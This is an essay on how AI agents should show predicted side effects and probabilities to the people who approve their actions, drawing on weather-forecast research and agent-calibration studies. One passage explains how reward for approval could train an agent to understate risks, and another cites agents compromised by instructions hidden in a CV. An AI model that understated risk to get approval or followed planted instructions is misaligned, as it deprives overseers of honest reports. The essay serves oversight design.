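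If the approver must choose between two versions of a request, the screen should show the results of both versions in each possible scenario, either in successive frames or as a list of differences. A separate range for each version would hide whether one is safer in every scenario. For questions about the general pattern, such as whether the damage would stay among customer records or spread in several directions, a set of still examples should work about as well as an animation.

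Fading shades are useful when the approver needs only a rough idea of where the effects will probably be, as with a phone's estimated position. They are a poor choice when approval depends on a particular threshold, because the approver can't read a probability from a faint colour.

All three displays are poor ways to show a 2% chance that the deletion destroys live customers' records. A 90% band leaves that outcome out, a fade makes it invisible, and 20 random examples will probably miss it. Whichever display the agent uses for the other outcomes, it should give this one its own line, with the probability, the number of records and how the deletion could spread to them.

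## Probabilities in numbers and in words

A designer who gives a rare disaster its own line on the approval screen still has to choose whether to express its probability as a number such as 2%, a phrase such as "a remote chance", or a coloured bar. People generally understand the number best, but they can't tell from the number alone what it is a percentage of, or whether 2% is too high.

### How likely is "likely"?

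People have taken the word "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, according to research summarised in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*. Their readings of "possible" form two clusters, one near 5% and the other near 55%. If an approval screen warns that a deletion will "possibly" reach live customers, one approver may take that to mean a 5% chance and another a 55% chance.

Intelligence agencies have tried to solve this problem with official scales that assign a range of probabilities to each phrase. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested such phrases on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart that linked twelve people to a central point, and judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. In one version, each link carried an English phrase,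 nearly always from the British scale. In the other two, the links varied in darkness or thickness.

On the British scale, "remote chance" means about 1% to 5%, but the participants' estimates ran from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%. Their median for "highly unlikely", the next phrase up, was 10%, so the medians for the two phrases were in the wrong order. Native English speakers might interpret "remote chance" more accurately, but Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts also took phrases for small probabilities to mean much larger ones. Assigning official ranges to the phrases has helped little, because people find it hard to set aside their own meanings.

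Lines that showed probability by their darkness or thickness worked no better than phrases. On a measure of how closely estimates followed the intended probabilities, where 1 is perfect, phrases scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. When the same item appeared twice, people repeated their estimate 84% of the time with phrases, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness. Nobody had told the participants how to read the lines, and about a fifth took a darker line to mean a lower probability, so a legend would probably have helped. The study did not test numbers, which intelligence agencies have long been reluctant to use.

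In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues compared words, colours and percentages by asking 489 students to follow 40 simulated storms, with seven forecasts for each. Some students saw the official categories "watch" and "warning", some a green, yellow or orange bar, and some a percentage. The chance of a tornado hitting their home was never above 40%. When it was between 25% and 40%, students overestimated it by an average of 42 percentage points with colours, 34 with watches and warnings, and 18 with percentages. Even students shown the percentage put it too high when they marked it on a line from "impossible" to "certain".

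Gulacsik and colleagues also cite evidence that people translate the same phrase into a higher percentage when the outcome is severe, and that using numbers reduces this bias. People who issue warnings may have a similar bias. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports that severity affected the likelihood categories chosen by Southeast Asian weather forecasters. "Unlikely" could therefore mean a different probability when the predicted side effect is damage to the billing system than when it is damage to a log file.

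Joslyn and Savelli describe a wildfire study in which a coloured map led to better evacuation decisions than text when people had to hurry, but there was little difference when they had time to think. In a shipping task, three kinds of chart and a plain sentence ("30% chance of ice >1 m thick") led to similar decisions. The sentence takes less space on an approval screen, and the temperature-bracket study showed that text can prevent gross misreadings.

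### What the percentage counts

In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). The respondents could answer that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last one. Two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most popular answer was 30% of the time. Some people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

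Anyone who chose the region or the time made the deterministic construal error, because they thought it would definitely rain. Experience with such forecasts helped only slightly. Dutch forecasters had published rain probabilities since 1975, but their institute's website explained a chance of 30% to 70% as "possible" rain "in some places", which confuses probability with area.

These misreadings did little harm when people were deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Those who understood the forecast said they would take one when the chance of rain reached 56% on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area.

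People can misread a percentage when they aren't told its reference class, which is the set of cases it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, and patients seemed less anxious when told this instead.

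The account-deletion forecast has the same weakness if the screen shows only "2% loss of live customer records". An approver could think that every clean-up destroys 2% of the 40,000 records at risk, or 800 records, when the forecast means a 2% chance of losing all 40,000. The average loss is 800 records either way, but a company might accept a small, predictable loss and still refuse to risk all 40,000 at once.

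The percentage also needs a stated time period. If a company approves a clean-up every week, and each one carries a 2% risk of disaster, the company will more likely than not have a disaster within a year. An approver who takes the 2% for an annual figure will badly underestimate the risk of making the clean-up routine.

The scope of a probability also matters. The US National Weather Service defines its rain probability as the chance of rain at any given point in the forecast area, whereas a website for the Italian town of Sirmione described the probability of rain as the chance of rain somewhere in the region, which can be much higher. An approver likewise needs to know whether a percentage is the chance of damage to one particular system or to at least one of several.

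The approval screen could show a fuller sentence: "Out of 100 requests like this one, about two would delete some 40,000 records of live customers, and the other 98 would delete none." This states what could happen and makes clear that the percentage is a share of requests, not a small loss on every request. The phrase "like this one" still needs explaining. For example, if only one clean-up in ten includes a reseller's parent account, and the deletion can spread only from those accounts, an overall chance of 2% means a 20% chance for a request that includes one.

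### Tornado warnings with probabilities

Even people who understand a probability may not make a better decision with it. Tornado warnings are a good test because the usual warning is an outline on a map with no probabilities, although the chance of a tornado varies widely inside it. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared this outline with five kinds of probabilistic warning, of which two used colour and three used numbers alone. The researchers ran two experiments and interviewed people in person.

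In both experiments, people who saw probabilities judged the chance of a tornado more accurately and trusted the warning more. Colour caused several misunderstandings. *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues, 2020), a conference summary of the first experiment, reports that colours made people overestimate the chance of a tornado and confuse that chance with the tornado's severity.

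The effect of showing probabilities depended on where the researchers drew the outline. When its edge marked a 10% chance, people shown probabilities made fewer correct shelter decisions at low probabilities, and more at high ones, than people shown the plain outline. Overall, their decisions were no better or worse by expected value (the average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability). When the edge marked a chance of about 30%, people shown probabilities made better decisions overall.

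A likely explanation is that everyone inside a plain outline gets a warning to act, even if their risk is only just above 10%. A person who sees "12%" may reasonably decide not to shelter because the tornado will probably miss, even if sheltering would be worth the trouble. Consistent with this, people with experience of tornadoes said in interviews that they would not take shelter at a 10% chance, but would look for more information and pass it on. An outline drawn at 30% leaves out most of the places where a low number could discourage people from sheltering.

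Earlier research also found that showing probabilities had the clearest benefits when the probabilities were high. In *Effect of Providing the Uncertainty Information about a Tornado Occurrence*, Miran, Ling and colleagues showed 50 people in Akron, Ohio, both plain warning areas and areas divided into coloured levels, with a key that gave the probabilities. When the chance of a tornado was 80–100%, about 96% said they would take shelter immediately if they saw the probabilities, against 76% if they saw the plain area. At 60–80%, the figures were 77% and 47%. Below 60%, the probabilities made no significant difference to what people said they would do, and at the lowest level some of the coloured displays left them less concerned than the plain area did.

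A much larger experiment found improvements above 50%, but its design complicates the comparison. McPherson, Thomas and Klockow (2015), in *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118*, asked 5,564 Americans to imagine running airports in the path of a storm. Participants could close an airport and lose revenue, or keep it open and risk losing twice as much, so closing was the better choice when the chance of a tornado was above 50%. People who saw probabilities made better decisions on both sides of that point, closing their airports more often above it and less often below it. The effect on closures reversed at 50% because of the costs the researchers had chosen.

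Students in the study by Gulacsik and colleagues also did better with percentages, although their risk was never above 40%. They lost between 303 and 447 points for taking shelter, and 1,500 if a tornado hit them unprotected. Students who saw percentages took shelter from 26% of the storms, compared with 37% for those who saw watches and warnings. Much of the difference was unnecessary sheltering.

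These results suggest that stating a probability makes people respond less to small chances and more to large ones. This helps when a small chance can safely be ignored, but it can be harmful when the possible damage is so great that even a small chance calls for action, as is usual with severe side effects of an AI agent's actions. A competent agent will rarely propose a deletion with a 60% chance of destroying live customers' records. It is much more likely to propose one with a 2% chance, and "2%" on its own may reassure an approver who ought to refuse.

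### When 2% is too high

An unlikely harm can be a greater risk than a likely one if it is severe enough. *Probability versus Consequences in Public Perceptions of Tornado Risk* (Allan, Ripberger and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 2% chance of a devastating tornado may be a greater risk than a 90% chance of a light one. An approver therefore needs to consider the probability together with what the company would gain and lose.

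Suppose the clean-up is worth $5,000 to the company if it goes well, and costs $500,000 if the deletion spreads to live customers. Refusing only forgoes the gain. If p is the chance that the deletion spreads, approval is worth (1 − p) × 5,000 − p × 500,000 dollars on average. This is positive only when p is below 5,000/505,000, or about 1%. At 2%, approval loses an average of $5,100 per request, so the approver should refuse the request as written, even though 98 of every 100 such requests would do no harm.

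The threshold falls quickly as the possible harm grows:

| Cost if the harm occurs | Approve a $5,000 gain only if the chance of harm is below |
| --- | --- |
| $5,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | 9.1% |
| $500,000 | 0.99% |
| $5,000,000 | 0.10% |

Few people could guess these thresholds from the size of the harm. Phrases are also too coarse for such decisions. At a 0.5% chance of harm, approving the $500,000 risk gains $2,475 on average, and at 5% it loses $20,250. An agent that called both chances "remote" would hide the difference that should determine whether the action is approved.

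The approver may also be able to look for more information first, like the people who would do so instead of sheltering at 10%. Suppose a dry run costs $200 and reliably shows whether the deletion will spread. The approver can then allow the 98% of requests that are harmless and stop the rest, which is worth an average of $4,700 per request. This is better than refusing, and it is better than approving at once if the chance of harm is above 0.04%, the point at which the expected loss exceeds $200. This is the most favourable case, because a real dry run can miss effects outside the systems it covers. But a screen with only "approve" and "refuse" could leave out the best option.

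### The case for a sharp line

Meteorologists reasonably defend warnings with a sharp boundary because a person either goes to the shelter or doesn't, and a warning is useful only if it gets people to act in time. Some evidence supports them. When the warning's outline marked a 10% chance, people who weren't shown probabilities made more correct decisions in low-risk areas than people who were. Students who saw watches and warnings were also more cautious than those who saw percentages, and Gulacsik and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between precision and caution.

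But this argument only supports drawing a line where people should change their decision. The edge of the hurricane cone marks where two-thirds of past forecast errors fell, regardless of the cost of evacuating. If an agent's diagram shades every system with at least a 10% chance of changing, that cutoff is equally arbitrary. If the clean-up could cost $500,000, the cutoff should be 1%. An approver who treated 10% as the limit could allow a request with a 9% risk, at an average loss of about $40,000.

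A sharp threshold exaggerates the difference between 0.9% and 1.1%, but this does little damage if the threshold is in the right place, because mistakes close to it cost little. With a 1% threshold, approving at 1.1% loses an average of $555, and refusing at 0.9% gives up $455.

People can still make poor decisions when the category boundaries are in the right place. In the student experiment, the boundaries matched the best decisions exactly, so a warning or an orange bar appeared only when taking shelter was the best choice. Students who saw the categories could have made the best decisions by sheltering only then, but they also sheltered at other times and lost more points than students who saw percentages. The instructions explained what a watch and a warning meant and that warmer colours meant a higher chance, but not that the boundaries had been chosen to fit the costs.

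Words tied to a probability threshold can help. McPherson and colleagues told half of their participants that there was a "high chance" of a tornado when the probability was above 50%, and a "low chance" when it was below. At one middle distance from the storm, people who saw only an outline on the map closed their airport 52% of the time after "high chance" and 24% after "low chance". People who saw the same outline without these words couldn't tell the more dangerous storms from the others at that distance. Participants who received the words also made fewer errors overall.

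Readers need such guidance even when they are given a number. When the map gave a 40% chance, 45% of people fairly near the storm closed their airport, compared with 26% of those farther away, although their risk was the same. *Cartographic Design for Improved Decision Making* (2020), the journal version of the experiment, lists distance from the storm, the warning boundary and the colours as map features that affect how people judge risk. An approver could similarly discount a 2% risk to a system drawn at the far edge of a diagram.

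Stating both the probability and the threshold is probably the best approach. Gulacsik and colleagues mention earlier research on simpler tasks, in which people made even better decisions when a forecast combined a number with an explicit warning. "High chance" would be a misleading label for 2%, so the screen could say: "2% chance of losing 40,000 live customer records. For a loss this large, the company's approval threshold is 1%." None of these experiments used a threshold as low as 1%, so this wording would need testing.

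A single public warning can't suit everyone, since sheltering is easy for someone with a basement and hard for someone who must drive to a shelter. A company can set a threshold more easily because the approver decides on its behalf, but the threshold has to change with the harm. In the earlier diagram, the agent shaded the archive, which had an 11% chance of $5,000 in damage, and left out billing, which had a 9% chance of $200,000 in damage. If the action is worth $5,000, the threshold is 50% for the archive and 2.4% for billing, so the screen should flag billing and not the archive.

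Checking each system against its own threshold can still let a bad request through. If ten systems each have a 1% chance of $200,000 in damage, each is below its 2.4% threshold, but the total expected damage is $20,000 for an action worth $5,000. The screen should therefore compare the total expected damage with the gain before labeling a request as within the company's threshold. It should also show the costs used in the calculation, because an approver who knows that the billing records have no backup may have good reason to think $200,000 is too low.

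## When the forecast itself is wrong or incomplete

Comparing a 2% risk with a 1% threshold helps only if the 2% is roughly right. An approver can read the display correctly and still approve a disastrous action because the agent misjudged the risk or missed a side effect.

### Chance, a faulty model and unlisted effects

Part of a 2% risk may be chance. For example, the agent may know exactly how the database works, but the deletion will spread only if a nightly job happens to start while the deletion is running. The agent's model of the database may also be wrong, perhaps because its map of the links between tables is out of date. And the forecast may omit some effects entirely, such as a crash in a billing program that reads the customer table without the agent's knowledge.

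*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "direct" uncertainty, which is doubt about a fact or number, from "indirect" uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the knowledge behind it. Its example is a coin that somebody flips and covers. The chance of heads is a half, or about 51% if the coin was heads-up before the flip. But if a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads, and the usual calculation is worthless. The paper also notes that the true answer may be "none of the above", as when the culprit isn't on the list of suspects, and that it is hard to put a probability on this.

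The right decision depends on the source of the 2% risk. The earlier clean-up is worth $5,000 if it goes well and costs $500,000 if the deletion spreads. If the 2% is pure chance, no check will help, and the approver should refuse. But suppose the agent doesn't know whether the list includes a reseller's account. If it doesn't, which is 80% likely, the deletion can't spread. If it does, the deletion spreads one time in ten. The overall risk is still 2%, but a $200 check of the list would let the approver go ahead when there is no reseller's account and refuse when there is one. This is worth $3,800 on average after the cost of the check.

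Automated gates may also work better with separate figures. *CASEL* (2026) describes a gate that uses the probability of failure, the consequence, reversibility, ambiguity and the freshness of the evidence to choose whether to run an action, check it or send it for approval. In a simulation, 7.02% of runs with this gate had harmful side effects, compared with 14.75% for a gate that ranked actions by uncertainty alone. The gain on real systems could be quite different, because the designers of a simulation decide how harm arises in it.

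### Why the hurricane cone has a record to draw on

The Hurricane Center makes the same kind of forecast for every storm and soon learns how far off it was. Those errors include the effects of bad luck, model weaknesses and anything the forecasters never thought of. The Center can size the cone from the last five seasons' errors without knowing how much each cause contributed, as long as the coming season resembles those five.

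With conformal prediction, an agent could use its record of similar clean-ups in the same way. But many requests are new, such as the first deletion from a particular combination of tables. If the company switches to a newer language model, the old errors came from a forecaster it no longer uses. Nobody learns what a refused action would have done, either, so the record covers mainly the requests that looked safe.

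Even a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If 20 similar clean-ups have gone well, the risk per request could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the risk is below 1%, the company would need 299 clean-ups without a disaster. It could reach that number sooner by counting every deletion by any of its agents, but many of those would have little in common with the one awaiting approval.

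### How well agents predict their own results

Without a record, the approver has to rely on the agent's own estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code), and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run the tests.

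With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimated success rate was 73%, but the true rate was 35%. The estimated and true rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates also barely distinguished working patches from failed ones. Given one of each, the reviewing agent was more confident in the working patch only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

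Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual success, from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. But GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction reduced GPT's calibration error to one point, though a company needs a record of outcomes to make such a correction.

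Newer models seem to be better calibrated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Recent models were also better at telling their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on a benchmark of general research tasks, where some of the newest were worse at it.

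An approver needs forecasts that are calibrated and that also distinguish actions likely to succeed from those likely to fail. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but approvers can't use that figure to decide which requests to refuse.

These studies tested judgments of whether a task would succeed or had succeeded, not predictions of what an action would change. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the account deletion. Four models were given small collections of database records, averaging about eight records each, and had to predict exactly which records a query would select. The 300 queries combined known pitfalls. For example, the condition that a field be "greater than null" seems to match every record where the field has a value, but it matches none. The models then tried again with a tool that let them run the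 query.

| Model | Exact records predicted | Correct with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 92.1% |

Three of these models had written the queries, and they got 10% to 31% of their own wrong. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, they usually listed too many records, which would make a deletion look worse than it is. Opus 4.8 listed too few in 63% of its errors, so an approver would have underestimated the damage. Everyday error rates should be lower because the queries were deliberately tricky. The models gave no confidence figures, so the test doesn't show whether they would have flagged their mistakes.

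Indirect effects are harder to predict. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) used a copy of a business system with more than 4,000 rules that change records automatically. They asked models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list every change an action would cause. Accuracy was below 30%, and the lists were consistently too short. The scoring was strict, since a prediction counted only if the table, the column and both the old and new values were right. Many errors came from confusing a person's name with an internal ID, but that confusion doesn't explain why the lists left out changes, which an approver would then never see.

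### Confidence laundering

An agent's uncertainty can also get lost between one step and the next. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for what happens when an uncertain decision becomes a command, data field or answer that looks certain, and the next program or agent relies on it too much.

Suppose an agent chooses between three search queries. In one case it assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times. The search tool receives identical text, so neither the tool nor anyone who studies the query later can distinguish a firm choice from a near tie.

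The account deletion could easily go wrong if the agent is unsure which accounts to delete and the forecast doesn't show it. For example, the company asked the agent to remove "stale" accounts, and the agent was unsure whether that meant unused for one year or for three. It chose one year and wrote a command with an exact cutoff date. A dry run then reports that the command would delete exactly 1,200 accounts. The approver now knows what the command will do, but not that the agent was almost as likely to choose three years.

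Shi and colleagues tested how much of this doubt survives with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, that answered questions by searching the web. For each question they collected 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. They measured the spread by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all 20 agree and grows as they scatter. A separate classifier then had to pick out the questions with widely scattered answers, using different amounts of information about the model's state:

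| What the classifier received | Ranked an uncertain case above a certain one | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 61.8% | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The ranking figures are a better guide than accuracy. About 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain by one of the thresholds Shi and colleagues used, so a classifier that always answered "uncertain" could score well.

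The internal state did best. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found something similar in other small models, whose success on programming and database tasks could be predicted more accurately from their internal states than from their outputs. But an approver can't read an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The written description preserved far more information than the score, and a person could read either. A description such as "I wasn't sure whether stale means one year or three" also shows the approver what to ask, unlike "confidence: 64%". The reader in this experiment was a program, so the results don't show that people would use such a description well.

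### Forecasts from the party that needs approval

The agent that proposes the deletion usually writes the forecast too. People who forecast the outcome of their own plans tend to be optimistic. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) summarises the original studies of the planning fallacy, in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take. Observers who received information about the task predicted later finishing times and drew more on past experience.

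A forecast's warnings can also become unclear without anyone intending to mislead. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to support its policy. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that a later review found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had not made the intelligence committee's warnings about the evidence clear enough.

Training could also teach an agent to understate risk. Suppose the agent earns one point for each completed task and nothing for a refused one, and the approver allows any request with a stated risk below 1%. If the true risk is 2% and the agent states 2%, the approver refuses and the agent earns nothing. If it states 0.5%, the approver allows the request and the agent earns 0.98 points on average. Removing this advantage would require a penalty of at least 49 points for each disaster, and disasters would have to occur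 and be noticed during training. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a reward.

Rewarding accurate forecasts as well is a weak protection against understated small risks if the same agent also benefits from approval. One standard reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this reward is highest when c is the true probability. But if the true probability is 2%, stating 0.5% lowers the average reward by only (0.02 − 0.005)², or 0.000225 points, compared with the 0.98 points gained from approval. With a logarithmic score, the average reduction is larger, but still only about 0.013 points.

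The evidence is indirect. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate the chance that it would complete its task. On a simulated shopping site, a model trained with the task reward alone gave a successful attempt a higher chance than a failed one only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. When training also rewarded good estimates, this rose to 82–88%. In a text game about household tasks, rewarding good estimates reduced the calibration error from 42 percentage points to below 12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

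Ordinary task rewards may fail to teach good forecasting, but suitable rewards can teach it. Hathidara's agent didn't need anyone's approval, so the experiments don't show whether training an agent to win approval leads it to understate risks.

Having a separate system make the estimate removes the conflict of interest, but the estimate may still be wrong. The reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study had no incentive to estimate high, yet they were still far too confident. GPT favoured its own patches by 23 percentage points, but Gemini also favoured GPT's, by 19, and every reviewer was overconfident about every model's patches. Consulting several models may not help either. When the study's three models estimated the chance of success before work began, they agreed on the likely outcome for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

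*SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail in which a separate model forecasts the risks of an agent's actions on a computer. The guardrail caught immediate and delayed risks, but its failures showed that it was limited by its reasoning and by the safety policy it had to apply. The agent also has to use the forecast correctly, and Zhao and colleagues cite research in which agents seldom consulted a forecasting model or misread its predictions.

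A separate forecaster probably helps most when it has different evidence, such as a dry run or the company's record of past errors. Its role can also be limited to forecasting. *EvoBelief* (2026) instructs its forecasting model to evaluate exactly the proposed action and forbids it to edit, recommend or authorise anything. The model's answer includes a "critical unknown" field, where a doubt about the model can be recorded separately from the percentage.

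### Do people use a statement of confidence?

Such a field is useful only if approvers use it. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people combine a probability forecast with the forecaster's confidence in it. Ninety people recruited online decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and not sending them before a freeze cost $6,000, so sending them was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above about 17%.

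Participants saw each forecast as a 20-dot quantile plot. They first judged 12 forecasts without a confidence label, then 36 labelled as high, medium or low confidence. In the instructions, low confidence meant that the forecast was for a remote area that the scientists had never forecast before and lacked information about. An agent working on an unfamiliar database similarly lacks experience and information.

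People sent blankets at higher forecast temperatures as the stated confidence fell, although the dots stayed the same. They took slightly more risk than was optimal when no confidence level was stated, and were more cautious than the dots alone justified when the stated confidence was low. Between these two conditions, about half of them changed their cut-off temperature by less than 1°F, while 17 changed it by more than 2°F.

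The extra caution may well have been right. The best cut-off was a forecast of 33.9°F, assuming the dots showed the true spread. If low confidence means the true spread is 50% wider, the best cut-off rises to 34.9°F. But "low" was not defined numerically, so nobody could work out how much extra caution was appropriate.

The comparison with forecasts that had no confidence statement is also weaker than it looks, because participants always saw those forecasts first. People were more cautious even with "high confidence" than with no statement, but practice could explain that. The differences between high, medium and low are more reliable, because participants saw those labels in random order.

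A second experiment, with 90 people, also varied the spread of the dots. Stated confidence had a smaller effect than the spread did. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of participants took more risk when the forecast was labeled low-confidence than when no confidence was stated. An approver may therefore notice a wide range but pay little attention to a note below it that the agent has never used this database. Padilla and colleagues still recommend stating confidence whenever possible, and the average results support this.

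Deep uncertainty, where forecasters can't agree on a model or on probabilities, is harder to express. Van der Bles and colleagues describe two approaches from climate science. One assigns probabilities to several competing models, and the other rates confidence in words, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They found little research on how audiences respond, though some of it suggests that admitting limited knowledge doesn't necessarily put people off.

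For the account deletion, a range of probabilities might be clearer than either. The screen could show a risk of 0.1% if the map of the tables is complete, but perhaps 10% if it isn't. Since the company's threshold is 1%, the approver can see that the decision depends on the map and should ask someone to check it. If both figures were above the threshold, checking the map would not change the decision.

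### Effects nobody listed

A range of probabilities still covers only effects that somebody thought of. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Each assignment looks permissible, but the first brings the employee's total above three, which triggers a rule that lowers their security clearance. A second rule then takes away equipment they are no longer cleared to hold, while the agent sees only two success messages.

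Giving agents a log of every database change helped somewhat. With the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30% of tasks without breaking a rule, up from 4%. An agent can read the log only after acting, so it helps an approver only if the action gets a trial run first, as with Caper.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests that approach on 11 tasks in which routine commands, such as one that cleans up build files, have hidden destructive side effects. In three of them, the damage came from a compiled program whose source code the agent couldn't read. No agent reliably prevented the damage on its own. With the proposed file system, the user could still reject a harmful change that the agent had accepted.

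When no trial is possible, a company can use logs of earlier actions to estimate how often its forecasts miss a side effect. If three of 60 fully logged actions had a side effect missing from the forecast, 5% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next forecast will also miss something. If none of the 60 did, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. The logs must cover the systems where unforeseen side effects happen, and even then the estimate doesn't show what the next one will be or how bad it could be.

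Enforced limits are useful here because they work even when nobody predicted the side effect. A cap on deleted rows stops a cascade through a table that the agent had no information about. But the cap won't stop a forgotten program from emailing 40,000 customers that their accounts are closed, unless someone has also limited the emails.

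## Whether findings about forecasts hold for people who approve AI actions

The people in the forecast experiments were judging hurricanes, tornadoes, temperatures and late buses, not actions proposed by an AI agent. Applying their results to approval screens takes an argument with three premises:

1. People who read forecasts often take a drawn edge for a limit, or take uncertainty for size or fact.
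2. People who approve an agent's actions read predicted side effects in the same way.
3. What approvers decide depends on what the screen shows them.

If all three are true, a misleading display of side effects will cause some bad approvals, and a better display will prevent some of them.

The evidence that forecast readers make these mistakes is fairly good, although the clearest experiments on edges used few people. There is also some evidence that the screen affects what approvers decide. The claim that approvers read like forecast readers is the weakest, because nobody seems to have tested it directly. Even if it is true, the effects may differ in size for approvers. For example, the eight students evacuated more of the outer towns when they saw moving tracks, but we can't use that result to estimate how many deletions a better diagram would stop.

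### How approving differs from reading a forecast

Approvers may well make the same mistakes, since both students and experts made them with several kinds of forecast. If a mental shortcut causes the mistakes, it shouldn't matter whether the forecast is about temperatures or deleted accounts. But approving an AI action differs from looking at a hurricane map, and some of the differences should affect how often people make these mistakes.

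Repetition should help approvers learn about ordinary outcomes. An approver may see fifty clean-up requests in a year, far more than the number of hurricanes a Floridian sees approach. In the account-deletion example, about 7% of clean-ups exceed 1,500 deletions, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the fifty will. If the screen shows the final count each time, the approver will probably learn that 1,500 isn't a ceiling. But most clean-ups that exceed 1,500 do so by a small and harmless amount, so the approver may also conclude that exceeding it never matters. Fifty clean-ups are too few for an approver to learn reliably about a disaster that happens 2% of the time.

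Approvers should also benefit from being able to check the facts. A resident can't find out in advance where a hurricane will land, but an approver can often open the list of accounts or ask for a dry run. In practice, people may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents tested and looked over the agents' work, but their checks never turned up the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found defects far more often in some tasks than in others.

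How well people check also depends on how much work it takes. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did office and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. For example, one agent ranked job candidates according to instructions hidden in a CV. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants later said they had noticed something unusual, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output.

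The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings. These percentages are rough, partly because the paper gives the size of the disclaimer group as 101 in one place and 183 in another. But the pattern is plausible, because an approver may verify a side effect if it takes ten seconds, but will probably trust the diagram if checking it means tracing links through twelve tables.

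Expertise helps less than one might expect. Knowing which tables matter, as an engineer does, is a different skill from reading a probability band. In the group that saw only a disclaimer, people with technical expertise noticed problems 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but a difference that small could easily be chance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that experts rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. Its example is an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

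Experts may also react to uncertainty differently from non-experts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that expert schedulers were less confident in their decisions when a forecast's uncertainty was drawn than when it was left out. Showing the forecast's past performance made no significant difference. Lower confidence may well be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, and the result doesn't show that the schedules got worse.

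Time pressure should make the misreadings more common. If people settle on one outcome because it takes less effort, they should do so more often when they are busy with something else, as approvers usually are. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they watched their agents depending on how much time they had, how tired they were and how risky the task felt.

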